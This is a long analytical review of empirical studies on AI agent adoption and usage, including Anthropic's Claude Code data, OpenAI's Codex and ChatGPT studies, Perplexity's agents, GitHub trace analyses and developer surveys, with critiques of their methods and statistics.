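| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success, sessions in trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| At least partial success, sessions in trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Failed with no code written, sessions in trouble | 19% | 5–7% (all other levels) |

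Most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate. Knowing the subject seems to matter more than having a coding job. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

The link with expertise is probably real, but the method may exaggerate it. Claude rated expertise and success from the same transcript, so a user may look more expert because the session went smoothly. A user who asks Claude to run the tests looks more expert and also makes the transcript more likely to contain passing tests, one of the hard signals of success. But experts who ran into trouble were generally attempting more valuable tasks, which would make their advantage in those sessions look smaller than it is.

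Many users leave without confirming the result, so sessions without verified success didn't necessarily fail. Success rates can also overstate how useful the agents were. Anthropic couldn't see whether people kept the code, and in the logs that Baumann and colleagues studied, only 59% of the code that agents wrote ended up in users' commits.

### Is there a deployment overhang?

In the February study, Anthropic claims that models could handle much more autonomy than they exercise in practice, and calls this gap a "significant deployment overhang".

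Part of Anthropic's evidence is that the longest turns lengthened steadily. If the models' abilities had been the only limit, Anthropic argues, these turns should have jumped in length with each new release. The steady growth suggests that users' trust, their ambitions and improvements to the product also played a part. Anthropic also cites data on its own staff. From August to December 2025, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

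Neither observation is strong evidence of an overhang. People don't all switch to a new model on release day, so a real jump in ability could show up as a gradual rise. Jellyfish Research did see a spike after one release, with the longest turns on Opus 4.7 passing 150 minutes before settling near 90. In the staff figures, ability and freedom increase together, so we can't tell from them whether one is lagging behind the other.

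Anthropic compares its data with results from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, the 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes. At first sight, this suggests that people were letting Claude work for only a seventh of the time it could manage.

The two figures measure different things. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a time horizon as a measure of difficulty, expressed as the time a human expert would need, and reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes. If Claude worked seven times as fast as a person, it would finish a task of that length in about 41 minutes, and the gap would disappear. The estimate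 is also very uncertain. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so to close the gap Claude could need to work anywhere from under 3 to 29 times as fast as a person.

Anthropic acknowledges most of this. It says that the two metrics are not directly comparable and adds in a footnote that it does not try to reason across them. Yet the main text concludes that the two metrics together suggest people give models less latitude than the models can handle, which seems to contradict the footnote.

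Later figures somewhat weaken the speed objection. Baumann and colleagues compare their 55-minute turns with a METR estimate of 12 hours. An agent would have to work 13 times as fast as a person to close that gap, which is probably more than METR means by "several times".

But people might keep turns short for other reasons. A 50% success rate is too low for a lot of work, and METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR's test tasks are also cleaner than most real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Often the user may have nothing longer to delegate. As one Hacker News reader pointed out, most requests are quick questions or tiny fixes.

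A fairer comparison would express real sessions in human working time. METR (2026) tried this with 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI, and its total was between 1.5 and 13 times the time staff actually spent. These ratios use the person's time rather than the agent's, so they can't directly correct Anthropic's comparison. Like any study of logs, this one also omits tasks that no one has tried. People mostly use AI where they expect it to succeed, so if models do have unused ability, much of it will be in those tasks.

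Agents can probably do more than people let them, given how many users approve every action by default, but these studies don't show how much more. Limiting agents this way is not necessarily a mistake. A hospital may keep a clinician in charge however well the system performs on tests, because someone has to answer for the decision. Participants in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), a study of agents in healthcare, reported that the systems in use were tightly constrained assistants under human oversight, though vendors advertised them as capable of autonomous clinical reasoning.

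## What do OpenAI's studies of ChatGPT and Codex show?

OpenAI has published two large studies of how people use its products, one about chat and one about agents, and both rely on automated labels. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. A language model labeled one message from each conversation, so no researcher read what users had written.

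The study covers only the consumer plans (Free, Plus and Pro), not business or education accounts. Chatterji and colleagues also left out users who had opted out of having their messages used for training, gave their age as under 18, or weren't logged in, as well as deleted conversations and deactivated or banned accounts.

*How People Use ChatGPT* classifies a message as "asking" if the user wanted information or advice, "doing" if the user wanted ChatGPT to produce something, and "expressing" if the user wanted neither. Asking made up 49% of messages, doing 40% and expressing 11%. Among work-related messages, doing made up about 56%.

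Like automation in the Economic Index, "doing" need not involve an agent. One of the study's examples is "Rewrite this email to make it more formal". The study has no figures on tool calls, and its sample ended only about two months after OpenAI first released Codex in April 2025. The data may also miss some people who switched to agents. Technical help, which includes programming, fell from 12% of messages to around 5% in a year, and Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programming may have moved to the API and to agents such as Codex.

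The model's labels agreed fairly well with human labels. On 149 messages from a public collection of chats, its classification of each message as asking, doing or expressing matched the most common human label with a kappa of 0.74. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. Pairs of human labellers reached only 0.60 with each other.

### Three groups of Codex users

In their June 2026 study of Codex, Johnston and colleagues compare individual accounts (the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans), organizational accounts (Business and Enterprise) and OpenAI's staff.

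| Measure, to June 11, 2026 | Individual | Organizational | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used Codex in the past 28 days | Under 1% | 17.3% | Almost all |
| Codex's share of output tokens | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Never ran Codex tasks in parallel in the past week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |

The first row is a share of people who used either ChatGPT or Codex, while the last row covers only Codex users. The middle row pools each group's tokens, so heavy users dominate the figure, and the average organizational user's share is far lower than 63.3%.

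Fewer than 1% of individual users use Codex, but their Codex use accounts for 16.5% of all output tokens. On average, they generate at least about 20 times as many tokens on Codex as the average user generates on ChatGPT.

These figures compare Codex only with ChatGPT, so a company whose engineers use Claude Code and whose other employees use ChatGPT would appear to use no agents.

The samples differ between figures. Johnston and colleagues used 3% of users to measure growth among developers and non-developers, and 4% of individual and organizational users to measure what people use Codex for. To measure task length, they used the 0.1% opt-in sample of individual accounts described earlier, which may not be typical. The comparisons between occupations cover only organizations with good records of job titles, and at the median one, OpenAI had titles for 84.2% of workers.

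### Most of the work is still software

A classifier sorted each request by the result the user wanted. In the earlier example, fixing the monthly report would count as code implementation, and adding the leap-year test would count as code validation. Johnston and colleagues calculated each user's mix of tasks and then averaged the mixes, so a person with a thousand requests has the same weight as a person with ten.

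Software tasks were the most common in all three groups. Besides writing code, they included answering questions about existing code and "engineering operations", such as managing repositories and setting up the environments in which software runs. Organizational users concentrated more on writing and understanding code. OpenAI staff did more research, engineering operations and business work (such as recruiting and finance).

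The paper's grouping probably overstates software's share somewhat, because it counts "application management" as software-related. That category includes ordinary office work, such as entering records into forms and carrying out tasks on websites. It also includes configuring Codex itself, a task nobody had before they started using Codex.

Johnston and colleagues also labelled each user as a developer, a general knowledge worker or a personal user, based on the kind of request they made most often. When the paper's more detailed categories are added up, developers made up about two-thirds of organizational Codex users and three-fifths of individual ones. Knowledge workers made up about 26% of organizational users and 30% of individual ones. OpenAI's *The Next Era of Knowledge Work*, released earlier the same month, puts knowledge workers at about 20% of Codex users. The two counts may use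 different periods or definitions, but the gap is a reason to treat both as approximate.

The distinction between developers and other workers is also unclear. According to the earlier report, 72% of knowledge workers on Codex produced documents, spreadsheets or other files each week, but 47% used it for engineering operations and 46% for code implementation. These shares overlap because each person is counted under every kind of work they did at least once.

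Johnston and colleagues checked the user labels against the job titles of a small sample of employees. The classifier labeled over 90% of engineers as developers and over 90% of sales staff as knowledge workers. Those are easy cases, so the check doesn't show how well the classifier handles a data analyst or a product manager who builds prototypes.

The labels also affect the growth figures. Johnston and colleagues assigned labels based on requests from the 30 days before June 11, 2026, but used them to count users back to August 2025. Anyone who stopped using Codex before mid-May would apparently have no label. If so, the early counts are too low, which makes the growth rates, such as a 137-fold rise in non-developers with individual accounts, too high.

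The paper lists the five most common job titles in each group. The groups look sensible, with "Senior software engineer" under engineering and "Legal counsel" under legal roles, but the list doesn't show how often titles are misclassified. The paper also gives the instructions for the classifier that assigns task categories, but it doesn't report a test against human labels like the one Chatterji and colleagues ran. The task mix is therefore less well supported than the chat study's split between asking and doing, though it is more relevant to agents.

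### Running several agents at once

A Codex user can run several tasks at once by starting each in its own thread. Johnston and colleagues counted two turns as parallel if they ran in different threads and overlapped for more than 30 seconds. They recorded each user's highest number of parallel turns during the week before June 11, 2026.

About a third of outside users ran turns in parallel at some point that week, and most of them never ran more than two at once. Nearly nine in ten OpenAI staff ran turns in parallel, and 28.6% ran five or more at once. Johnston and colleagues describe these employees as overseeing a team of agents. That may be right, but the figures are based on each person's peak, which can last half a minute, so someone who briefly ran five agents counts the same as someone who manages five all week.

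OpenAI's report from earlier in June gives a higher figure. As Help Net Security's *Codex knowledge work expands into research, reports, and spreadsheets* (2026) summarizes it, about 50% of Codex users had more than one task running at the same time on a given day. This daily figure may be higher than the weekly one because the two have different denominators. Suppose 30 people use Codex every day and always run tasks in parallel, while 70 people use it one day a week and never do. Over the week, 30% of users run parallel tasks. On an average day, only ten of the 70 use Codex, so 30 of that day's 40 users, or 75%, run parallel tasks.

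The daily figure therefore better describes the people using Codex at a given moment, and the weekly figure better describes everyone who uses it. The 30-second rule may also explain some of the gap.

### Running time

On June 11, the median OpenAI employee who used Codex had it running for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile recently averaged about 71 hours of running time a day, a total that adds together turns running in parallel. That is equivalent to about three agents running nonstop for 24 hours, or about nine running throughout an eight-hour working day.

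These totals measure how much agent time a person used, not how long any agent worked unattended. They can't be compared with the length of Claude Code's turns, because 2.5 hours could consist of 200 turns of 45 seconds each.

The totals also include some waiting. Johnston and colleagues removed gaps of more than 30 minutes, which they say often occur because the agent needs the user's input. But if an agent asks for permission and the user replies 20 minutes later, those 20 minutes presumably count as running time. However, the totals leave out headless use, so they miss some of the work that people supervise least.

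The paper reports that the median user outside OpenAI ran Codex only intermittently during the day. At the 99th percentile, daily running time grew by about 25% among organizational users and 50% among individual users over the period studied, compared with nearly 88% among OpenAI staff since April 7.

### Are people delegating longer tasks?

Johnston and colleagues also estimated how long each request would have taken a person, the measure METR uses for its time horizons. They gave a small OpenAI model, gpt-5-mini, the text of each conversation and asked how many minutes of hands-on work an experienced person would need for the request without AI.

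The share of sampled individual users who sent at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. Over the same period, the share who sent at least one request of an hour or more rose from 35.4% to 70.2%. In May, 80.6% sent at least one request of over 30 minutes. The data for February and March are partial, so the figures for those months are less reliable than those for December and May.

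These are shares of people, so they can rise even if the typical request stays the same size, because a person who sends more requests has more chances to send a long one. If all users were alike and every request had the same chance of being long, users would have had to send about 2.8 times as many requests in May as in December to produce the rise in the one-hour share. Such an increase is quite possible for a product that was improving quickly.

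But the same increase in requests would have raised the eight-hour share from 2.1% to only about 6%. Users would have had to send about 14 times as many requests to reach 25.6% without changing the kind of request they made. Compared with the one-hour result, the eight-hour result is therefore much better evidence that people began to ask for bigger pieces of work.

Another possible explanation is that the model's estimates drifted upwards. OpenAI's announcement of the study, *How agents are transforming work* (2026), confirms that the model had access to Codex transcripts. If longer transcripts led it to give higher estimates, and newer versions of Codex wrote more, the estimates would rise even if users asked for the same things.

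The December figure may also rest on very few people. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports more than 5 million weekly users in early June, and Johnston and colleagues report more than fivefold growth since January 1. Codex therefore had roughly a million weekly users or fewer at the start of the year, and a 0.1% sample of a million users is 1,000 people. The monthly count would be higher, but the sample excludes organizations and people who refused to let their data be used for training. The 2.1% could easily represent a few dozen people or fewer. Chance is unlikely to explain a rise to 25.6%, but the exact size of the increase, about twelvefold, is uncertain.

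To test the estimates, Johnston and colleagues had the same model estimate solving times for 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. The estimates correlated at 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers and at 0.69 with the site's difficulty scores. The estimates therefore tend to be higher for harder problems, but they account for less than half of the variation in solving times.

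The test is less informative about the eight-hour threshold. Contest problems are self-contained puzzles that people are supposed to solve within a few hours, whereas a day's work in a real project may depend on old code and unclear instructions. A correlation also doesn't show whether the estimates are too high or too low. If the model doubled every true time, the correlation would be unchanged, but the tasks it put at eight hours would take four. The model's estimates were longer than the times in the Codeforces records, a gap that Johnston and colleagues attribute partly to the speed of competitive programmers. OpenAI's announcement calls the thresholds "directional rather than exact", which seems fair. A constant bias would make the threshold wrong in both months, but a real increase between them would still show up.

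The estimates also refer to the work people asked for, whether or not it was completed successfully. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) says the one-hour requests were estimated to "save" more than an hour of human work, but the study didn't measure savings. A user who asked for a complete accounting system and got one that didn't work would still count towards the 25.6%.

On whether people give agents less than they can handle, the result suggests that a fair number of users at least try large tasks, but it doesn't show how often. The largest requests tend to come first. In May, the first turn of a thread was more than twice as likely as the fourth to contain a request for work that would take a person over an hour, so people seem to hand over the main job and then ask for smaller changes.

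### Can OpenAI's staff show where other workplaces are heading?

Johnston and colleagues accept that OpenAI is not a typical organization today. They present its staff's use of agents as an example of what use may look like when there are few barriers to adoption. In its announcement, OpenAI goes further and says that the pattern among staff "reflects what we believe will be the future of work".

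The order in which Codex spread gives some support for this. In January 2026, OpenAI's engineers already did more than half of their AI use on Codex, measured in output tokens, while its legal and recruiting teams barely used it. Among today's organizational customers, engineers are also well ahead of legal staff. Johnston and colleagues say that these customers look much like OpenAI in the second half of 2025. OpenAI's other departments then caught up quickly. In legal and recruiting, Codex's share rose from about 20% in early April to 75% within a month.

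However, that rise coincided with a company-wide effort to use Codex in more kinds of work, including training sessions and regular feedback. According to the paper, OpenAI staff also have no limits on how much AI they use, know the latest models well and often share tips, and many of their tasks are close to the systems the company is developing. Codex was improving at the same time. Because the study covers one company and has no comparison group, it can't separate the effect of a better product from that of the company's effort to increase use.

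The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* objects that OpenAI is measuring a product it sells, ahead of a possible stock market listing, and that no independent party has verified the figures. David Holtz and Prasanna Tambe, the two university-based authors who hold no post at OpenAI, worked on the study as paid contractors. The paper does describe OpenAI's training and internal push to get staff to use Codex, so The Next Web is wrong that it doesn't address whether the company encourages use. The paper doesn't say whether managers rewarded or required it.

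I'd be surprised if OpenAI had miscounted its own employees' tokens.

Generalizing from OpenAI to other employers is the weaker step, because it depends on whether the obstacles elsewhere are temporary. Some probably are, since prices can fall and companies can train their staff. Others may last, because a law firm has to protect its clients' confidentiality however good the agent becomes, and few employers can ask the agent's developers to fix problems they run into.

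Johnston and colleagues argue that if adoption depended only on what the models can do, groups with access to the same models would use them in similar ways. Because the three groups differ so much, they conclude that adoption also depends on access to files, managers' expectations, workers' skills and arrangements for reviewing the work. If they are right, better models alone will not lead other organizations to use AI as OpenAI does.

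In June 2026, the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many output tokens as in November 2025. Part of that growth comes from the switch to Codex itself, because an agent writes commands and code on the way to an answer that a chatbot might give directly. Virtualization Review's *Codex Study Points to Work's Agentic AI Future* (2026) points out that output tokens are not the same as completed work or economic value.

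The staff figures show that agents can become the main AI tool even in legal and recruiting departments when use is unlimited and the employer pushes for it, but not how many employers will meet those conditions, or when. OpenAI has job titles for many of its customers, so it could check whether legal and recruiting teams at companies with generous usage limits and training programmes took up Codex as quickly as OpenAI's own teams did.

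## What can be learned from other agent products, public code and surveys?

Other studies draw on the records of smaller companies, the traces that agents leave in public code, or interviews with people who build agents. They find a rather different mix of work from the one in OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures.

### Records from other products

In July 2025, Perplexity launched Comet, its web browser with a built-in agent. Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025), in *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, analysed its use up to October 22. All but one of them worked at Perplexity. They measured growth from the records of millions of users. They studied occupations in a random sample of 100,000 users, and what people asked the agent to do in another sample of 100,000 who had used it.

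Yang and colleagues counted a query (one request from a user) as agentic only if the agent took control of the browser or acted in another application, such as an email program. They did not count web searches, because these change nothing outside the conversation. This test is stricter than Anthropic's and OpenAI's, under which any tool call can qualify.

| Topic | Share of Comet's agentic queries |
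|---|---|
| Productivity, such as editing documents and managing email | 36% |
| Learning and research | 21% |
| Media and entertainment | 16% |
| Shopping | 10% |

About 55% of the queries were for personal purposes, 30% for work and 16% for education. The most common task was help with course exercises. Programming was only one of nine kinds of work under productivity, and just under 2% of queries involved GitHub, even though software engineers made up 14% of the agent's users and sent 15% of the agentic queries. People who use coding agents for code seem to use a browser agent for other things.

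Perplexity opened its Comet browser to university students in September, at the start of the academic year, and promoted it on campuses, which probably raised the share of coursework in these figures.

The staged release also complicates a finding about early adopters. People in the first group to get access made nine times as many agentic queries each as those who got access on October 2, when Comet opened to everyone. But the first group had about 15 weeks to make them and the last group had about three, so the first group made less than twice as many per day. The first group was also not typical, because it consisted of subscribers to a $200-a-month plan and people selected from a waiting list.

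The study's main gap is use by organizations, because Yang and colleagues excluded business and government accounts. The 30% for work therefore covers only work that people did through personal accounts. The study also left out people who had opted out of having their data used for training, and all queries in the browser's private mode. Yang and colleagues dropped the few queries that triggered more than one call to the browser or an outside application, because the user's intent was harder to infer. Some of those queries were probably for more complicated jobs.

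Perplexity's second agent product, Computer, runs in the cloud and takes on longer tasks. In *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026) compared it with Search, the company's conversational search product. They paired Computer and Search sessions that opened with nearly identical queries and treated each pair as two attempts at the same task. Computer worked on its own for an average of 26 minutes per session, compared with 33 seconds for Search.

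A typical session is much shorter than the average. A table published by gmagazine gives medians of nine minutes for Computer and 14 seconds for Search. It also gives an average of 5.3 queries per Computer session, or about five minutes of work per query.

Matching the opening words does not fully match the task. Someone who types "compare electric cars under $40,000" may want a quick pointer or a complete spreadsheet, and someone who wants the spreadsheet is more likely to open Computer. Some of the gap in working time would then come from what users wanted. The early users were also unusual, because Computer was open only to subscribers on Perplexity's top consumer plan when it launched in February (Fortune, 2026).

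Yang and colleagues also estimate that Computer cut the time for a matched task from 269 minutes to 36. Search runs for about half a minute, so nearly all of the 269 minutes is an estimate of how long a person would need to do the rest. PPC Land objects that Perplexity supplied the data, that the study compares only Perplexity's products and that three of the four authors work there. These objections matter more for the time savings, which depend on the researchers' assumptions, than for the 26 minutes, which the company could read from its logs.

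Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied tens of thousands of users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. *The productivity impact of coding agents* (Schulz, 2025), a summary published by Cursor, reports that about 61% of the requests that opened a conversation were to write code. Most of the rest were to explain code or errors, or to plan. RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* reports that 76% of the people using the agent were software engineers.

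Sarkar also compared organizations that were using Cursor before it had an agent with organizations that did not use Cursor during the study. After the agent became the default, the first group merged 39% more pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) relative to the trend in the second. Companies that adopt an AI editor early may differ from others in ways that affect their growth, so Cursor may not have caused the whole increase. Cursor's records also don't cover the work people give to agents outside the editor. *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, a later study by Melas-Kyriazi and Sarkar, followed developers at 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026 and found that they used AI more as the models improved.

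A broader study of GitHub developers separates agents that work alongside a person from agents that work alone. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, linked the public activity of more than 100,000 developers to records of their AI use. They estimated how many more commits developers made after taking up each kind of tool:

| Tools in use | Increase in commits over no AI |
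|---|---|
| Autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types | 40% |
| Autocomplete and interactive agents | 140% |
| Autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents | 180% |

The increases are cumulative. A developer who made 100 commits without AI would make 240 with the first two kinds of tool and 280 with all three, so autonomous agents add about 17% to the commits made with the first two. The number of projects rose much less, by 50% with all three. Commit counts are therefore a poor measure of how much finished work agents contribute. Developers may also take up a new tool just as they start a busy period, which would make the tool look more effective than it is.

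Research on OpenRouter found that 58% of its tokens were in programming. Stein presents this as a figure for agents, whereas Yang and colleagues, in their Comet study, describe the same research as a study of chatbot use. Both are partly right, because OpenRouter carries requests from agents and from ordinary chat programs. The 58% is good evidence that most of OpenRouter's traffic is programming, but weaker evidence about how agents are used.

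### Traces of agents on GitHub

Coding agents often leave marks in the projects they work on, so researchers can look for agent use without help from the companies that sell the agents. In the earlier example, the agent's fix to the monthly report might include a line naming Claude as co-author. The project might also contain a file called CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, where developers write instructions for agents, such as how to run the tests.

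Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, searched 128,018 GitHub projects for such marks. They compiled nearly 200 detection rules for 63 agents, covering four kinds of evidence:

- files that configure or instruct an agent
- commits that name an agent as author or co-author
- branches (separate lines of work within a project) whose names follow an agent's usual pattern
- labels on pull requests

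Identifying agents' work in public code takes several kinds of evidence because agents leave different traces. Codex, for example, often leaves none in the commit but can be identified from the pull request.

The team has published estimates for several dates. The October figure comes from a companion paper, *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026). The last two rows come from a follow-up by Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026).

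| Projects | Date | Estimated share with agent use |
|---|---|---|
| Established projects | Mid-October 2025 | 15–19% |
| Established projects | February 2026 | 22–29% |
| Established projects | Early April 2026 | 26–33% |
| Projects created after August 29, 2025 | Early April 2026 | 72–76% |

The lower number in each of the last three rows is the share of projects where the researchers found at least one trace. The higher number allows for some of the use they missed. In April, 18,768 of the established projects had agent files or signs of them, but only about 65% of these also had a commit that the rules could link to an agent. If agent commits are equally hard to detect in projects without agent files, then the 15,015 projects where researchers found only commits represent about 23,200 projects with agent commits but no agent files. Together, the two groups make up about 42,000 of 127,670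 projects, or 33%.

Even the higher figure could be too low. Developers can turn off the co-author line in Claude Code's settings, and they can keep an agent's files out of the public project. Robbes and colleagues detected some of these hidden files by checking whether each project's list of files to leave out named them. That list was the only file-level sign of an agent in 2.4% of established projects and 11.8% of new ones. People who hide the files are probably more likely than others to hide the co-author line too. If so, the adjustment is too small. An agent used only to explain code may also leave no trace.

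Instruction files can also lead to overstated estimates of agent use, because a developer can add one and never use the agent. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of such files in 22,854 popular repositories, warns that the presence of a file does not show whether or how people use agents there.

Robbes and colleagues checked by hand for false alarms in about 400 each of the flagged files, commits and pull requests. They found almost no clear errors, and the highest rate was about 2%, among commits. However, the samples came from projects with both agent files and agent commits, where agent use was most certain. Projects with only one kind of trace may contain more errors. Checking flagged items also can't show how many agents the rules missed.

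The share of projects with agent use is likely to be higher than the share of developers who use agents, because one trace is enough for a project to count and a project with many contributors has more chances to leave one. If each contributor had a 5% chance of leaving a trace, a project with ten contributors would have a 40% chance of counting. Consistent with this, 11% of the established projects with the fewest contributors had agent files in April, compared with 22% of those with the most.

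The 72% figure for new projects needs the most caution. The sample included only projects with at least 5,000 lines of code, 100 commits and ten stars. New projects had at most seven months to reach these thresholds, which is easier with an agent writing much of the code, so the thresholds favoured agent users. Many of the new projects were also about agents, such as tools for Claude Code. The gap between new and established projects is large enough that some of it is surely real, but 72% is not a good estimate for new software in general.

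### Tools made for agents

Stein's catalogue of public tools includes some that let agents book tickets, read company records or move money. Tools for software development make up 67% of the catalogue and 90% of the downloads.

Stein divides the tools by what they let an agent do. A perception tool reads information, a reasoning tool analyses it, and an action tool changes something, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools grew from 27% to 65% of downloads. Most of that growth came from general-purpose tools, such as tools for controlling a browser or a whole computer.

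However, a general-purpose tool is weak evidence of what the task is. An agent that controls a browser could use it to check the weather or to move money out of a bank account. To estimate the stakes, Stein matched each tool to an occupation in O*NET and used the database's rating of how much that occupation's decisions matter. Most action tools were rated medium-stakes, but tools for financial transactions were a fast-growing exception. The rating describes the occupation, so a tool for a high-stakes job gets a high rating even if people use it only for routine parts of that job.

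The catalogue can also miss most of what a coding agent does. Claude Code and similar products have built-in tools for reading and editing files and running commands, which developers don't need to download separately. Baumann and colleagues counted about two million tool calls in SWE-chat, a collection of public coding sessions, and only 1.4% went to tools that users had added through MCP, the standard that Stein's tools use. The proportion may be higher in office work, where an agent needs connections to email, calendars and customer databases.

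The catalogue is more useful as an early sign of what agents will do. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024. Anthropic added a calendar tool to its chat product in April 2025, and OpenAI did the same that August. In a trial with British financial authorities, Stein's team used the same approach to watch for tools that let agents make payments.

### Complete coding sessions

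A full session record shows what people asked for and what the agent did, while traces and tools show only that an agent was probably present. The September 2026 release of SWE-chat contains almost 18,000 sessions with 229,000 user prompts, all recorded with a logging tool made by the company Entire.

Baumann and colleagues sorted the sessions by who wrote the code that developers finally committed:

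| Who wrote the committed code | Share of sessions |
|---|---|
| The person wrote all of it | 25% |
| Both wrote some | 34% |
| The agent wrote more than 99% | 41% |

The last group, which Baumann and colleagues call vibe coding, grew from under 20% of sessions in February to over 50% in recent months. Developers in the first group wrote the code themselves and used an agent to explain code, find faults or manage files. GitHub searches for agent-written commits could easily miss them.

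Baumann and colleagues found that 12% of all prompts asked for new code, fewer than the 18% that asked about existing code. The 12% is much lower than Sarkar's 61% for Cursor, but Sarkar looked only at the first request in a conversation. A developer may open by asking for a feature and then send ten messages about bugs and tests. The categories also differ, since Baumann and colleagues count debugging separately and put nearly a third of prompts under "other".

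SWE-chat's bias towards successful work could be large. Abandoned sessions never reach the collection, and nobody knows what share of all sessions they make up. A language model gave the recorded sessions an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculated that if 10% of all sessions were abandoned and deserved a score of zero, the average would be 65.9. If 30% were, it would be 51.2.

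The collection is also lopsided. About 16% of sessions, or nearly 2,900, come from Entire's own repository, while the other 706 repositories average about 21 each. The first release, in April, was more concentrated. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) narrowed that release to Claude Code sessions in which the agent had written all the code, with a few further exclusions. About 31% of the remaining sessions came from Entire's repository, so the paper used no more than four sessions from any repository.

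As the collection grew from 205 to 707 repositories, the share of agent-written code that survived into commits rose from 44% in the April release to 59% in September. Agents may have improved, but the group of users also changed, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%. The two overall percentages can't separate these effects.

Using a second public source reduces dependence on one logging tool. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines an early version of SWE-chat with 14,789 sessions from SpecStory, which exports agent conversations as text files. The SpecStory sessions go back to September 2024 and come from 1,441 repositories, none of which appear in the SWE-chat data. They still come from people willing to publish their conversations.

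### Asking the people who build agents

A survey can cover agents that companies run privately. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 20 teams and 306 survey responses, collected between April and November 2025. One team had built an agent to help clinicians get approval from insurers, and another had built one to assist sales staff.

Only 86 of the 306 survey responses described a system in production or in a pilot, and the main results use those 86. Some results rest on even fewer answers because all the questions were optional.

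Among these 86 systems, 68% carried out at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to judge the quality of the agent's work. Respondents could name more than one field of application, and 48% named technology, 44% finance and banking, and 42% corporate services. The finance figure is based on 69 answers, so its margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way even if the sample were random.

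Pan and colleagues advertised the survey at a summit on agents, at a meetup, in an online course and on social media, so the sample was not random. They acknowledge that respondents probably lean towards their own professional networks. Several of the researchers work at Intesa Sanpaolo, an Italian bank, which may have helped raise the share for finance. People whose agent projects had failed were presumably less likely to answer, and the filter would have removed most of them anyway.

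Each response also counts once, though some agents had tens of users and others had over a million a day. The survey therefore describes the range of agents that organizations have built, and Pan and colleagues say that readers should not treat its percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. It is most informative about why teams make certain choices, which logs don't record. For example, interviewed teams said they limited what their agents could do to keep them reliable.

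### Comparison with the large developers' figures

The sources agree that software is the largest use of agents wherever developers are the main customers, but its share varies widely:

| What the source counts | Share that involves software |
|---|---|
| Downloads of public MCP tools | 90% |
| Public MCP tools | 67% |
| Tokens on OpenRouter | 58% |
| Tool calls on Anthropic's API | Nearly 50% |
| Sessions in Anthropic's Cowork | Under 16% |
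| Comet queries carried out on GitHub's website | Under 2% |

The first four rows support each other less than they appear to, because they share much of the same bias. People who download an MCP tool, send requests through a router or connect a program to Anthropic's API are usually developers or work with one. The last two rows come from products made for a wider public. The Comet figure is only a rough indication, since people can program on other websites, but it fits the pattern.

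Pan and colleagues recorded the field in which an agent works, whereas most of the other sources recorded the task. An agent that writes code for a bank could therefore count as finance in their survey and as software in Anthropic's data. This may be why their results, in which finance comes so close to technology, look like an exception.

The survey and the Claude Code data are more alike in how closely people supervise agents than the survey's ten-step limit suggests, because a typical Claude Code session also has around ten actions per prompt. They differ more at the extremes. Claude Code users can let a turn run to hundreds of actions, while many of the surveyed teams had built a fixed sequence of steps that the agent could not extend. A step in the survey may also be larger than a single tool call.

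Cursor's records fit Anthropic's findings on experience. Cursor developers with more years of work accepted the agent's changes more often and were more likely to ask for a plan before any code. Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions one by one and that experts get more work from each prompt. Sarkar measured experience by years of work, while Anthropic measured it by use of the product and skill at the task. The agreement makes it less likely that the pattern is limited to one company's users.

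The clearest difference is in personal use, which accounts for 55% of Comet's agentic queries. When Johnston and colleagues sorted Codex users by their most common kind of request, only about a tenth of those with individual accounts were personal users. The Comet figure counts queries rather than people, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Codex began as a tool for programmers, while Comet is a browser, which people already use for shopping, videos and coursework.

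## Why does the answer change with what is counted?

The same activity can look different depending on whether one counts users, sessions, turns, tool calls or tokens. Logs published in *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) show how large the differences can be. They cover 4,265 coding sessions by 43 developers, who used Claude Code, Codex or both.

| Unit counted | Claude Code | Codex | Claude Code's share |
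|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 2,676 | 1,589 | 63% |
| Estimated cost at list prices | $22,700 | $17,800 | 56% |
| Output tokens | 96.9 million | 90.1 million | 52% |
| Calls to the model | 140,338 | 216,823 | 39% |
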